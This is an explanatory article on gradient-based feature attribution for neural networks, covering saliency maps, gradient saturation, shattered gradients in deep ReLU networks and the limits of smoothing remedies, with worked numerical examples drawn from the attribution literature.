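# Gradient saturation, shattered gradients and smoothing remedies in feature attribution

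## What an input gradient says about a prediction

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving every input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a number that represents its part in that prediction. For neural networks, the attributions that take the least computation use the derivative of the output with respect to each feature and treat a large derivative as a sign of importance. This can mislead in two known ways. The derivative can be close to zero for a feature that mattered a great deal, and in deep networks it can change sharply between inputs that look identical. Researchers have responded with methods that average derivatives over many inputs or use differences from a reference. They still dispute whether the cleaner pictures these methods produce describe the network any better.

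### From class score to saliency map

An image classifier takes an image x, a list of pixel values, and computes a score S_c(x) for each class c. It predicts the class with the highest score. Most classifiers also convert these scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Attribution methods usually start from the logit. A class probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, which is the reason Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave for using logits in a related technique in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

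The input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of one class score with respect to the input features. Each entry is the rate at which the score changes as one feature changes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pixel whose red value rises from 232 to 233 while the cat score falls from 96.5% to 96.4%. Dividing the change in the score by the change in the red value approximates the partial derivative. Doing this for a whole image would take one extra run of the network per input value, and a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values.

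Backpropagation computes all of these derivatives at once. Take a network with one hidden unit, whose score is 4 · max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), at the input (3, 1). In the forward pass, the hidden unit receives 2·3 − 1 = 5 and outputs 5, so the score is 20. The backward pass starts with 1 at the score and multiplies it by the output weight 4, then by the hidden unit's slope at 5, which is 1, and then by each of the input weights, 2 and −1. The gradient is (8, −4). In a large network, the backward pass goes through more layers and adds up the products over many routes, but one forward and one backward pass are still enough, however many pixels there are.

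A saliency map is an attribution for an image, drawn as a picture with one value per pixel. For the gradient version, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each partial derivative and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three channels. Such choices change the picture considerably. Taking the absolute value hides the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. A few pixels also tend to have much larger gradients than the rest, and Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that a map can come out almost entirely black unless one caps the values, for instance at the 99th percentile.

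*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed the gradient of the class probability as an explanation of a prediction, and tried it on flower measurements, handwritten digits and molecules. Four years later, Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep convolutional networks, producing saliency maps for ImageNet photographs.

### Sensitivity and contribution

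In a linear model, the gradient provides nearly everything needed to explain a prediction. For y = 2a + 3b, the gradient is (2, 3) at every input. At a = 5 and b = 1, the output is 13, and multiplying each feature's gradient by its value attributes 10 to a and 3 to b. This method is called gradient × input, and it is exact here, since setting a to zero lowers the output by 10.

The two vectors nevertheless rank the features in opposite orders. The output responds more strongly to b, while a supplied most of the 13. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives a financial example of the same difference. Suppose that capital in ten years is 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another, and an investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The gradient (1.05, 10) shows that the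 next dollar should go into the second investment. It is a poor guide to where the final $115,000 came from, since the first investment produced $105,000 of it.

Sensitivity is how the score would change if a feature changed slightly, while contribution is how much the feature added to the score compared with its absence. Ancona and colleagues call the corresponding methods local and global attribution. In their view, building an adversarial example (an input altered slightly to change the prediction) requires sensitivity, whereas an explanation usually calls for contribution. The two are easy to confuse. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) first says that a large gradient marks where a small change would most alter the prediction, then describes such a pixel as one the network is "looking at".

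Contribution, unlike sensitivity, requires a reference input that stands for "feature absent". The literature on Integrated Gradients, a later method that relies on one, calls it the baseline. The linear example implicitly used zero. With a reference of a = 4 and b = 0, the contribution of a shrinks from 10 to 2, because only one unit of a now counts as present. The network does not determine which input means "absent". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual candidates, including the all-zeros input, the average of the data, a sample from the training set and a blurred copy of the image.

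Once there is a reference x′, one can ask that the books balance. An attribution has completeness if its scores sum to the output at the input minus the output at the reference:

Σᵢ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

where φᵢ is the attribution of feature i and f is the chosen class score. In the example with reference (4, 0), the attributions 2 and 3 sum to 5, and 13 − 8 is indeed 5. Completeness constrains only the total. A method that put the entire difference on one arbitrary pixel would pass.

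Gradient × input implicitly uses zero as its reference. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black has the value 0, a map of a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. Multiplying by the image also makes maps look sharper, but some of that sharpness may come from the image itself, because an edge between black and white pixels shows up in the product even where the gradient has no edge.

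### What the slope leaves out

For a model that is not linear, the gradient gives the best linear approximation near the input. The first-order Taylor expansion states it as

f(x + h) = f(x) + ∇f(x) · h + remainder

where h is a step away from x, and ∇f(x) · h multiplies each partial derivative by the step in that feature and adds up the results. For a very small step the remainder is negligible. To remove a feature, however, one has to go all the way back to the reference, and that step need not be small. With a zero reference h equals −x, and the linear part predicts that the output will fall by exactly the sum of gradient × input. The method therefore takes the slope at x and extends it in a straight line to zero, whatever the function does in between.

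Sarpong and Commey's running example is the product f(a, b) = ab at the input (1, 1). The expansion around that point is exact once it includes the second-order term: f(1 + h₁, 1 + h₂) = 1 + h₁ + h₂ + h₁h₂. Gradient × input gives 1 to each feature, 2 in total, though the output is only 1. It drops the term h₁h₂, which equals 1 when both features go to zero and belongs to neither feature alone. A complete attribution has to divide this term somehow. With the reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature one half. With the reference (1, 0), only b differs from its reference value, so b gets the whole 1. Sarpong and Commey regard both attributions as valid for different comparisons, which seems right, and it means that a contribution stated without its reference is incomplete.

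### ReLU units and linear regions

Many of the networks in this literature are piecewise linear because their hidden units are ReLUs (rectified linear units), which output max(0, z). A ReLU's slope is 0 when z is negative (the unit is off) and 1 when z is positive (the unit is on). As long as the same units stay on, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so it is a linear function of its input. A linear region is a set of inputs on which the network is one such function, and the gradient is constant inside it. At the border between two regions, a unit switches on or off and the gradient jumps.

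One input and three units are enough to see this. Let

f(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2)

For negative x, every unit is off and f is 0. The slope is 2 from 0 to 1 and −1 from 1 to 2. Beyond 2, the slopes of the three units cancel and f stays at 1. The function is continuous, with kinks at 0, 1 and 2.

| x | f(x) | Gradient | Gradient × input | f(x) − f(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
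| 0.99 | 1.98 | 2 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 1.01 | 1.99 | −1 | −1.01 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The input and output barely change between the top two rows, but the gradient changes sign. As a result, gradient × input is exactly right in the first row and has the wrong sign in the second. In the bottom row the gradient is zero, even though returning x to the reference would lower the output from 1 to 0.

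Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, account for the gap exactly. The constants inside the units (here −1 and −2) are biases. The output of a ReLU network equals the sum of gradient × input over the inputs, plus the sum over the biases of each bias times the derivative of the output with respect to it. At x = 1.01 the only active unit with a bias adds (−3)·(−1) = 3, and −1.01 + 3 = 1.99. For a ReLU network without biases, gradient × input is therefore complete with a zero reference. Sarpong and Commey write that this holds only for linear models, which is too strict. Practical networks do have biases. Srinivas and Fleuret also count the shifts from batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, and found these often much larger than the explicit biases.

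An attribution can also sum to the output and still divide the credit unreliably. The network max(0, a) − max(0, a − b) has no biases, and for positive inputs it computes the smaller of a and b. Its output is 1 at both (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1), but gradient × input gives all the credit to a at the first point and all of it to b at the second, even though both attributions are complete.

Srinivas and Fleuret argue that, in general, no map can answer both questions at once. A map reflects sensitivity if, within a linear region, it depends only on the linear function there and not on the position of the input. It is complete, a property they define loosely, if the output can be recovered from the map and the input. A map with both properties would have to encode the whole linear function. But a linear function of D features has D weights and a constant, which makes D + 1 numbers, and a map has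 room for only D. A method therefore has to give up one of the two properties, and some of the disagreement between methods reflects which one their designers chose to keep.

### Two failures and an open question

The gradient can mislead as a measure of contribution by being too small or by varying too fast. It is too small under saturation, when a feature has already changed the output a great deal but the output is now almost flat in that feature. The standard demonstration uses a small network with two inputs. Gradients that vary too fast are called shattered gradients. They are almost uncorrelated at nearby inputs, so along a line they resemble white noise. A theorem ties this effect to depth, and a deep network has many more kinks than the three in the toy function.

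By 2009, Baehrens and colleagues had encountered problems similar to saturation and shattering. In one of their toy datasets, the middle of three clusters forms its own class, and the gradient vanishes at its centre even though horizontal position decides the class. Elsewhere, an outlier in the training data had distorted the gradients around it, and they suggested averaging the gradients in a small box around the point of interest. They attributed the distortion to a badly fitted model, which is a different cause from shattering, but their remedy resembles SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

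Judging such remedies requires two more terms, faithfulness and stability. Faithfulness is how well an attribution matches what the network computes, regardless of how clear it looks. Stability is how little an attribution changes when the input changes slightly and the prediction does not. Sarpong and Commey give a strict version of stability, in which the change in the attribution may never exceed a fixed multiple of the change in the input, and they note that raw gradients fail it in practice. An attribution can have one property without the other. A map that was the same for every image would be perfectly stable but uninformative, while a faithful map of sensitivity has to change abruptly wherever the network's gradient does.

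The best-known complaint about gradient saliency maps is that they look noisy. Bright pixels cluster roughly around the object, but many others are scattered across the image for no visible reason. Smilkov and colleagues suggested that these scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision, or that they might have a more superficial cause, such as meaningless small-scale fluctuations in the derivatives. The researchers thought the fluctuations were the more likely explanation but said they could not rule out the other.

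The scatter reflects correctly computed gradients. Mucsányi and colleagues stress that the gradient gives the true rates of change for infinitesimal steps, but they doubt that anyone wants an explanation of why the network preferred its class on this image over an imperceptibly different one. The maps do contain some information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to locate objects in a 2013 competition and reached a 46.4% error rate without training on object positions, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained for the task. That is decent evidence that the gradient is larger on and around the object, but much weaker evidence about any single bright pixel. Closer visual inspection will not settle whether a map is accurate, because people prefer maps that match their own expectations, as Ancona and colleagues warn, and a speckled map could accurately reflect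 a network that relies on speckle.

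## Saturation, where an input matters but has almost no gradient

A feature is saturated at an input x, relative to a reference x′, if moving it from its reference value to its present value, alone or along with other features, changes the output a great deal, but the partial derivative of the output with respect to that feature is close to zero at x. The first condition is needed because a feature that the network ignores also has a zero gradient. A sensible way to judge whether the derivative is close to zero is to multiply it by the feature's distance from its reference value and compare the result with the actual change in the output.

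The literature uses "saturation" more loosely than this. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, call a network saturated when its output flattens in the vicinity of the input. Later work, such as *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023), applies the word to flat stretches on the path from the reference to the input. That is a different condition. A flat stretch suggests saturation but doesn't prove it, because an output can be flat along one line while its gradient is large. For example, f(a, b) = 5a − 5b has gradient (5, −5) everywhere, but its output stays at 0 on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) because the contributions of a and b cancel. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, found real image classifiers whose gradients stayed well above zero where the logit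 hardly changed along the path.

The flatness can come from a single unit, from inputs that duplicate one another, or from the function that turns scores into probabilities. The obvious fixes affect these cases differently.

### A flat unit

The smallest example has one input and one ReLU. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

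with a reference of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises with slope 1 until x reaches 1 and is constant after that. Between the reference and the input it has gone from 0 to 1, but at x = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is gradient × input. Occlusion, which sets a feature back to its reference value and records the change in the output, has no trouble here. Setting x to 0 lowers the output by 1.

Saturation does not require an exact zero. The smooth function f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) never becomes completely flat, and its slope is 5·exp(−5x).

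| x | f(x) | Slope | Slope × x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.393 | 3.033 | 0.303 |
| 0.2 | 0.632 | 1.839 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 | 0.918 | 0.410 | 0.205 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 0.993, but the slope at 1 is only 0.034, so gradient × input recovers about 3% of the change. Gradient × input, shown in the last column, peaks at x = 0.2 and then falls as the feature gets stronger, even though the output keeps rising. Anyone who ranked inputs by this score would place the clearest cases of the feature below some weaker ones.

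The flat part can be anywhere in the network. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) gives an example where a hidden value y = 2x feeds into a function that caps it at 1. (The paper prints a maximum, but its numbers only work with a minimum.) At x = 1 the hidden value is 2, which is above the cap, so the gradient of the output with respect to y is zero. The gradient is also zero for anything that affects the output only through y.

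Sigmoid and tanh units, whose S-shaped curves are flat at both ends, saturate in the same way. They serve as gates in the LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence step by step, and control what it keeps in memory. A fully open or fully shut gate has almost no slope but can matter a great deal, as Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) point out in *Not Just a Black Box*. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) tested attribution methods on hand-built LSTMs with adjustable saturation. Integrated Gradients was much more resistant to saturation than gradient × input, though its scores shifted too. Saturation can make an attribution depend on details that barely affect what the network computes. Three of the networks produced qualitatively different heatmaps, although the quantity that distinguished them differed by less than 0.001.

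### Redundant inputs

With two inputs, occlusion can fail as well. The standard demonstration comes from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, the paper on DeepLIFT, an attribution method that works with differences from a reference. The network has one hidden unit h:

h = max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂)

y = 1 − h

At the reference (0, 0), the hidden unit h outputs 1 and y is 0. At the input (1, 1), h receives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and outputs 0, so y is 1. The backward pass starts with 1 at y and multiplies it by −1 to reach h. It then multiplies by the slope of the ReLU at −1, which is 0, so the gradient at the input is (0, 0).

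If i₁ drops to 0 and i₂ stays at 1, the unit receives 1 − 0 − 1 = 0 and still outputs 0, so y is still 1. By symmetry, occluding either input alone leaves y unchanged, and y falls to 0 only when both inputs are 0.

| (i₁, i₂) | y | Gradient | Fall in y if i₁ → 0 | Fall in y if i₂ → 0 | Fall in y if both → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 | (1, 1) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
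| (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At (0.4, 0.4) the network behaves like a linear model and all the columns agree. At (1, 0.5) the gradient has vanished, but occlusion still recovers half of the effect. At (1, 1) either input alone is enough to produce the output, so removing just one changes nothing. Such cases are plausibly common in photographs, where an animal's head and body may each be enough for the classifier.

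Guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks also fail on this network. Both change the backward pass so that ReLUs discard negative signals. The signal that arrives at h is −1, so both methods assign the inputs zero attribution, as Shrikumar and colleagues note. Another approach fits a simple model to the network's outputs near the input, but Sundararajan and colleagues object that the samples may all lie in the flat region. Here the nearest point at which y begins to decrease is about 0.71 away from (1, 1), and the network outputs exactly 1 for every sample closer than that.

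A complete attribution must sum to 1. The network is symmetric in the two inputs, so the natural split is 0.5 each. DeepLIFT avoids the problem of the zero slope by comparing h with its value at the reference.

### A squashed probability

Softmax adds flatness of its own. Write F_j for the logit of class j and p_t for the probability of the target class t:

p_t = exp(F_t) / Σⱼ exp(F_j)

The quotient rule gives the derivative of p_t with respect to its own logit as p_t(1 − p_t), and with respect to the logit of another class j as −p_t·p_j. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the input:

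∇p_t = p_t(1 − p_t)∇F_t − Σ_{j≠t} p_t·p_j ∇F_j

Miglani and colleagues derive an equivalent expression and then set the terms for the other classes aside to concentrate on the factor p_t(1 − p_t). There is no need to drop them. The other probabilities sum to 1 − p_t, so the same factor comes out of the whole expression:

∇p_t = p_t(1 − p_t) · [∇F_t − Σ_{j≠t} w_j ∇F_j], where w_j = p_j / (1 − p_t)

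Because the weights w_j sum to 1, the bracket is the gradient of the target logit minus a weighted average of the gradients of the other logits.

The factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.0099 at p = 0.99 and 0.000999 at p = 0.999. It therefore shrinks about 250-fold from p = 0.5 to p = 0.999, however strongly the logits respond to the input. It is just as small at p = 0.001.

Within one image, however, the factor multiplies every pixel equally, so it cannot change their order, and rescaling the map to its brightest pixel removes it. The factor matters when comparing the sizes of attributions between images or averaging gradients over inputs with different probabilities.

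Explaining the logit removes the softmax factor from the gradient, which is enough if the softmax was the only flat part. But if y in the two-input network were a logit, its gradients at (1, 1) would still be zero. The logit also leaves out competition between classes. A feature that raises all the logits equally does not change any probability, yet it receives a positive attribution for each class. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore suggest subtracting a feature's average contribution across all the logits from its contribution to each one. They justify this by noting that subtracting the same number from every logit does not change the softmax output.

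A saturating output can distort scores even when a method satisfies completeness, meaning that the contributions sum to the output's change from its reference value. In the DeepLIFT paper's example, a sigmoid (the two-class counterpart of softmax) receives x₁ + x₂, with a reference of zero for both inputs. The output starts at 0.5 and cannot exceed 1. With x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, the contribution of x₁ is 0.5. With both at 100, each contributes 0.25, so the score of x₁ halves even though its value has doubled. The contributions to the logit are 50 from x₁ in the first case and 100 from each input in the second, which is why the paper prefers the logit as the target.

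### The sensitivity axiom

Sundararajan and colleagues formalized the complaint about zero gradients as a requirement called Sensitivity(a). If an input and a reference differ in exactly one feature and the network's outputs for them differ, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. In symbols, following *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), if xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ, xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every other feature j, and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then the attribution of feature i is not 0. Their one-variable function shows that gradients violate Sensitivity(a). A companion requirement, Sensitivity(b), requires an attribution of zero for any feature on which the function does not depend.

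Sensitivity(a) sets no minimum size for an attribution, so the gradient of the smooth function 1 − exp(−5x) satisfies it at x = 1, despite being only 0.034. It also covers only pairs of inputs that differ in a single feature. It therefore does not apply to the common two-input illustration of saturation, where (1, 1) differs from (0, 0) in both features. Completeness does apply, and two zero attributions violate it because the attributions must sum to 1. Completeness also implies Sensitivity(a) if unchanged features receive zero attribution, as they do under Integrated Gradients, because a single changed feature must then account for the whole difference in output.

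Sarpong and Commey first cite raw saliency as satisfying Sensitivity(a) but not completeness, and later state that it fails Sensitivity(a). The counterexample shows that the later statement is correct.

Whether a zero gradient is actually a wrong attribution is a further question. For the one-variable function, the argument runs as follows.

1. An attribution should state how much of the output a feature accounts for, compared with its absence.
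2. The input x is the only feature. The output is 1 when x = 2 and 0 when x takes its reference value, so x accounts for a change of 1.
3. The gradient at x = 2 is 0.
4. The gradient therefore credits the feature with none of a change for which it was wholly responsible.

If 0 represents the absence of the input, premises 2 and 3 follow by arithmetic, so defending the gradient requires rejecting premise 1, for which there is a reasonable case. The derivative measures sensitivity, and at x = 2 the output is insensitive to x, which is what someone worried about small measurement errors would want to know. Shrikumar and colleagues consider it a limitation that gradients describe only local behaviour, not how the output changes over a range of inputs. But this is a limitation only for someone who wants to measure contribution, as premise 1 assumes.

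The reply seems right about the derivative, but it does not justify presenting a gradient map as a picture of the pixels that mattered, because doing so assumes premise 1. It also does not justify gradient × input, which estimates the contribution as 0 in the example when the true value is 1.

Occlusion at (1, 1) can be misread in the same way. It correctly gives each input a score of zero, because neither is necessary while the other remains. But the pair is necessary, so it would be wrong to conclude from the two zeros that the inputs are irrelevant.

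### Vanishing gradients and dead units

Saturation in attribution involves a small derivative of a class score with respect to the input, and it can occur in a network that has trained successfully. The vanishing gradient problem occurs during training, when the derivative of the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) with respect to the weights shrinks as backpropagation multiplies derivatives across many layers, so the early layers hardly learn. Flat activation functions can contribute to both problems.

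*Gradients of Counterfactuals* found saturation in an accurate image network, although one might expect a well-trained network to be free of it because saturated units hinder training. The paper hypothesizes that the gradients of important features are sizable early in training and shrink only once the network has learned those features well, when the input lies far from the decision boundary. It did not test this by following a network through training.

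A dead ReLU outputs 0 for every input, so its zero gradient is the right attribution, and Sensitivity(b) requires a zero attribution if the feature has no other route to the output. A saturated ReLU is off at the input being explained but on at the reference. *Not Just a Black Box* gives a network whose hidden unit has an activation of 2 at the reference (0, 0) and is off at (−1, −1). Switching the unit off lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.1, yet both gradients are zero at (−1, −1). Similarly, h in the two-input network goes from 1 to 0.

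Comparing a unit's activation at the reference with its activation at the input normally separates the two cases. However, a unit that is off for all the training data may still switch on for an unusual reference, such as an entirely black photograph.

### What the 2016 measurements found

*Gradients of Counterfactuals* was an early study of how common saturation is in a large image network. It examined GoogLeNet, a 22-layer classifier with 1,000 ImageNet classes, starting with a photograph that the network labelled "reflex camera" with probability 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. They concluded that the areas were irrelevant and that the gradient had failed to measure importance.

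That conclusion is slightly premature. A probability near 1 barely moves even when the odds change substantially, as the softmax factor suggests. Here the odds rose from about 159 to 1 to about 291 to 1. The blacked-out areas may have counted against the camera, and because the map used absolute values, evidence against the class would have appeared as bright as evidence for it. The test was also a form of occlusion, which can miss redundant evidence, though it does show that the network did not need those areas to recognise the camera. Most of the large gradients still lay outside the camera in the altered image, which is harder to explain in these ways.

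The main experiment scaled the pixel values of thirty random ImageNet images by a factor α, from 0 (black) to 1 (the original). As α increased, the probability of the top class leveled off for every image, and for most by about α = 0.2. This happened even for images whose final probability was well below 1. The top logit leveled off too, so softmax could not be the only cause.

The inner layers followed the same pattern. Once α exceeded 0.6, the cosine distance between the activations for the darkened and original images was below 0.01 in the deepest of the network's repeated blocks, which has 50,176 units. The paper's plots of Euclidean distance, which also flatten, are better evidence, because cosine distance compares only the direction of two vectors and would be near zero even if the activations kept growing in proportion. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by α multiplies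 the logit by α, so the logit curve could never flatten. The flattening must therefore come from the biases or from some operation other than ReLUs and weighted sums.

Each of these curves follows one line through the space of images, so they show flatness in the wider sense, along a path. For the camera image, the researchers also plotted the average size of the pixel gradients, which was large at low α and nearly zero close to the original image. These were gradients of the probability, so part of the decline came from squashing by the softmax, whose gradient factor is about 0.006 at a probability of 0.9938.

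Other networks saturated to different degrees. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, the flat part covered only α = 0.9 to 1. An LSTM language model's output flattened near the full input in nearly all of the twenty passages tested. In one passage, the model gave "than" a probability of 0.53 after "more". The gradient score for "more" was −0.0009, while its Integrated Gradients score was 0.66. Squashing cannot explain this small gradient, because the softmax factor is almost at its maximum at that probability.

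The researchers also compared gradients at the original image with Integrated Gradients. They blacked out the 5,000 pixels each method ranked highest, about 10% of the image, in steps of 100. Over 150 images, the score fell further when Integrated Gradients was used to rank the pixels. In a separate test on 100 images, Integrated Gradients placed a larger share of its attribution inside a hand-drawn box around the object in 82 cases, and the average difference was 8.4 percentage points. The researchers caution that blacked-out images are unlike anything in the training data, and that an object's surroundings can be real evidence for its class. The results suggest that gradients at the image rank pixels less well than Integrated Gradients, but they don't show that saturation is the reason, since erratic gradients would produce the same result.

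Saturation is also more common in some datasets than in others. On MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten-digit images, Shrikumar and colleagues used attribution methods to rank pixels by how much erasing them should turn one digit into another. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient × input, and they inferred that saturation is not common there.

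## Shattered gradients and the noise in trained networks

A saturated gradient is too small, but it usually stays small when the input changes slightly. A gradient can also mislead by changing too much from one input to the next. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) showed that in deep ReLU networks with random weights, the gradients at two different inputs can be almost uncorrelated. They were studying why very deep networks train badly without skip connections, even when careful initialisation keeps the gradients from vanishing or exploding. Their result later became a standard explanation for speckled saliency maps, although the connection is weaker than it sounds.

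### From brown noise to white noise

Image gradients have too many dimensions to plot, so Balduzzi and colleagues built a network with one input and one output. Each hidden layer has 200 ReLUs, and the network is untrained, with random weights. They computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2, about 0.016 apart. If the units were linear, the derivative would be the same at every input.

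With one hidden layer, the network computes

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · max(0, x − bᵢ)

and its derivative at x is the sum of the weights wᵢ of all units whose thresholds bᵢ lie below x. As x increases, it passes one threshold after another, and each adds a random weight to the sum. The derivative is therefore a random walk, and it approaches Brownian motion as the number of units grows. Signals of this kind go by the name of brown noise. They are jagged, but neighbouring values are similar because they share most of their terms. If 100 units are on at one point and the same 100 plus ten others are on at the next, the correlation between the two derivatives is √(100/110), or about 0.95.

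With 24 layers, the derivative jumps from one grid point to the next. The plot looks like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before it. The researchers checked this with the autocorrelation function, which gives the correlation between values a certain distance apart. As they added layers, the average function over 20 runs quickly changed from resembling that of brown noise to resembling that of white noise. The functions for deep networks with skip connections fell between the two.

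### Why the correlation halves at each layer

The gradient of a ReLU network at a given input is the sum of the weights of all paths active for that input. A path runs from the input to the output through one unit in each layer, and its weight is the product of the connection weights along it. A path is active if every ReLU along it has a positive output.

Suppose each of L layers has N units and the weights are independent, with mean 0 and variance 2/N, a common initialisation for ReLU networks. The theorem then reduces to counting paths through the network.

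1. There are N^L paths. If half the units in each layer are on for an input, (N/2)^L paths are active.
2. Each path weight is a product of L independent connection weights, so its variance is (2/N)^L.
3. Two different paths are uncorrelated, because each contains a connection that the other lacks, and the weight of that connection averages zero. The variances of the active paths therefore add up to (N/2)^L · (2/N)^L = 1.
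4. The gradients at two inputs share only the paths that are active for both. If a quarter of the units in each layer are on for both inputs, there are (N/4)^L shared paths, and the covariance is (N/4)^L · (2/N)^L = 1/2^L.

Since both variances are 1, the covariance is also the correlation. With N = 4 and L = 2, four paths are active for each input and one is active for both, so the correlation is 1/4. After ten layers it is about 0.001. This is the correlation between the gradients at two fixed inputs across random draws of the weights.

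The result depends mostly on the assumption in step 4 that a quarter of the units are on for both inputs. This is the share one would expect if a fair coin decided, separately for each input, whether a unit is on. Balduzzi and colleagues assume it for every pair of inputs, and their theorem does not include the distance between them. The assumption fails in the early layers for two photographs that differ by one grey level in one pixel, because few units there switch on or off between the two.

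The same counting applies to nearly identical inputs. If, in each layer, a share c of the units that are on for one input are also on for the other, the correlation between their gradients is c^L, where L is the number of layers. With 24 layers, the correlation is 0.79 for c = 0.99 but only 0.08 for c = 0.9. Whether gradients shatter between such inputs therefore depends on how quickly their activation patterns diverge from layer to layer. The 256-point experiment provides evidence that the patterns diverge, and the theorem explains why the correlation then collapses.

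In simulations of 100 networks, Balduzzi and colleagues found that the average share of units active for both inputs was indeed a quarter with batch normalisation. Without it, the share rose with depth, and by layer 50 most units were either active for every input or inactive for every input. A unit that is always active is linear, so such a network has fewer kinks to shatter its gradient. Batch normalisation makes better use of the ReLUs, but it also makes the gradients more like white noise.

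### What skip connections preserve

A residual network, or ResNet, adds the input of each layer to its output. In the simplified form that Balduzzi and colleagues analyse, leaving out normalisation,

x_l = x_{l−1} + β · W · max(0, x_{l−1})

where β scales the ReLU branch. The skip route is open for every input, while two inputs share only half of the active route through the ReLUs. With β = 1, each layer multiplies the variance of the gradient by 1 + 1 and the covariance by 1 + 1/2. The correlation after L layers is therefore (3/4)^L. At L = 10 that is 0.056, about 58 times the value for a network without skips, but the decay is still exponential. The variance has meanwhile grown 1,024-fold.

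With batch normalisation, the variance grows only linearly with depth, so each new layer changes the gradient by a smaller proportion. The correlation then falls roughly as 1/(β√L). Practitioners sometimes set β between 0.1 and 0.3, which weakens the ReLU branch further. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues give a correlation of about 0.7 when β is 0.1, and 0.1 when β is 1. The other values in the table follow from their formulas.

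| Network | Correlation at 10 layers | Correlation at 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| No skip connections | 0.001 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Skips, no batch normalisation | 0.056 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Skips, batch normalisation, β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Skips, batch normalisation, β = 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

(The short formula is only a guide to the trend. At β = 0.1 and 100 layers it gives a correlation of 1, and the lower figure comes from the full product over layers.)

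The researchers also compared gradients across a batch of 256 random photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, using convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers. In the two-layer networks, clusters of photographs had visibly similar gradients. This structure soon disappeared as depth increased in networks without skip connections, but was still apparent at 50 layers in those with skip connections and β = 0.1. A numerical measure of how closely the gradients resemble independent noise, averaged over 30 such batches, showed the same pattern.

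The result of this check is less worrying for explanation than for training, because the 256 photographs were different pictures and nobody expects the map for a dog to resemble the map for a truck. Training averages gradients over batches of different pictures, so it makes little progress if those gradients cancel. Balduzzi and colleagues tested this with an initialisation that makes the network start out exactly linear. With it, networks of nearly 200 layers without skip connections trained about as well as residual networks, whereas ordinary ReLU networks of that depth did worse than a linear model.

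The theory covers random weights only. Its authors expected shattering to decrease during training and called its effect on training an important open problem.

### How the term reached saliency maps

By 2020, papers on explanation methods were also using the term. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) identifies shattered gradients as the cause of the "white noise" appearance of several kinds of attribution map. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020), a widely used review, lists the shattered gradient among the main difficulties of explaining deep networks and presents SmoothGrad as a way to address it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) also justifies smoothing on the grounds that ReLU gradients fluctuate sharply, but acknowledges that the noise might encode real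 features of the model.

This literature describes two different kinds of white noise. Balduzzi and colleagues found white noise in gradients along a line of inputs, while the noise in a saliency map runs across the pixels of a single image. Their toy network takes a single number as input, so its saliency map would be a single pixel and could not be speckled. A single linear layer with independent random weights does have a speckled map, but its gradients do not shatter, because the map is the same for every input.

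Four things that the literature tends to run together are worth keeping apart.

| Phenomenon | What the gradient does | Small example |
|---|---|---|
| A single kink | Jumps once, where a unit switches on or off | max(0, x) at x = 0 |
| Shattering | Becomes almost uncorrelated between nearby inputs | The 24-layer network on the 256-point grid |
| High curvature | Changes quickly but continuously | A ReLU with a slightly rounded corner |
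| Visual noise | Varies erratically between neighbouring pixels of one map | A linear layer with random weights |

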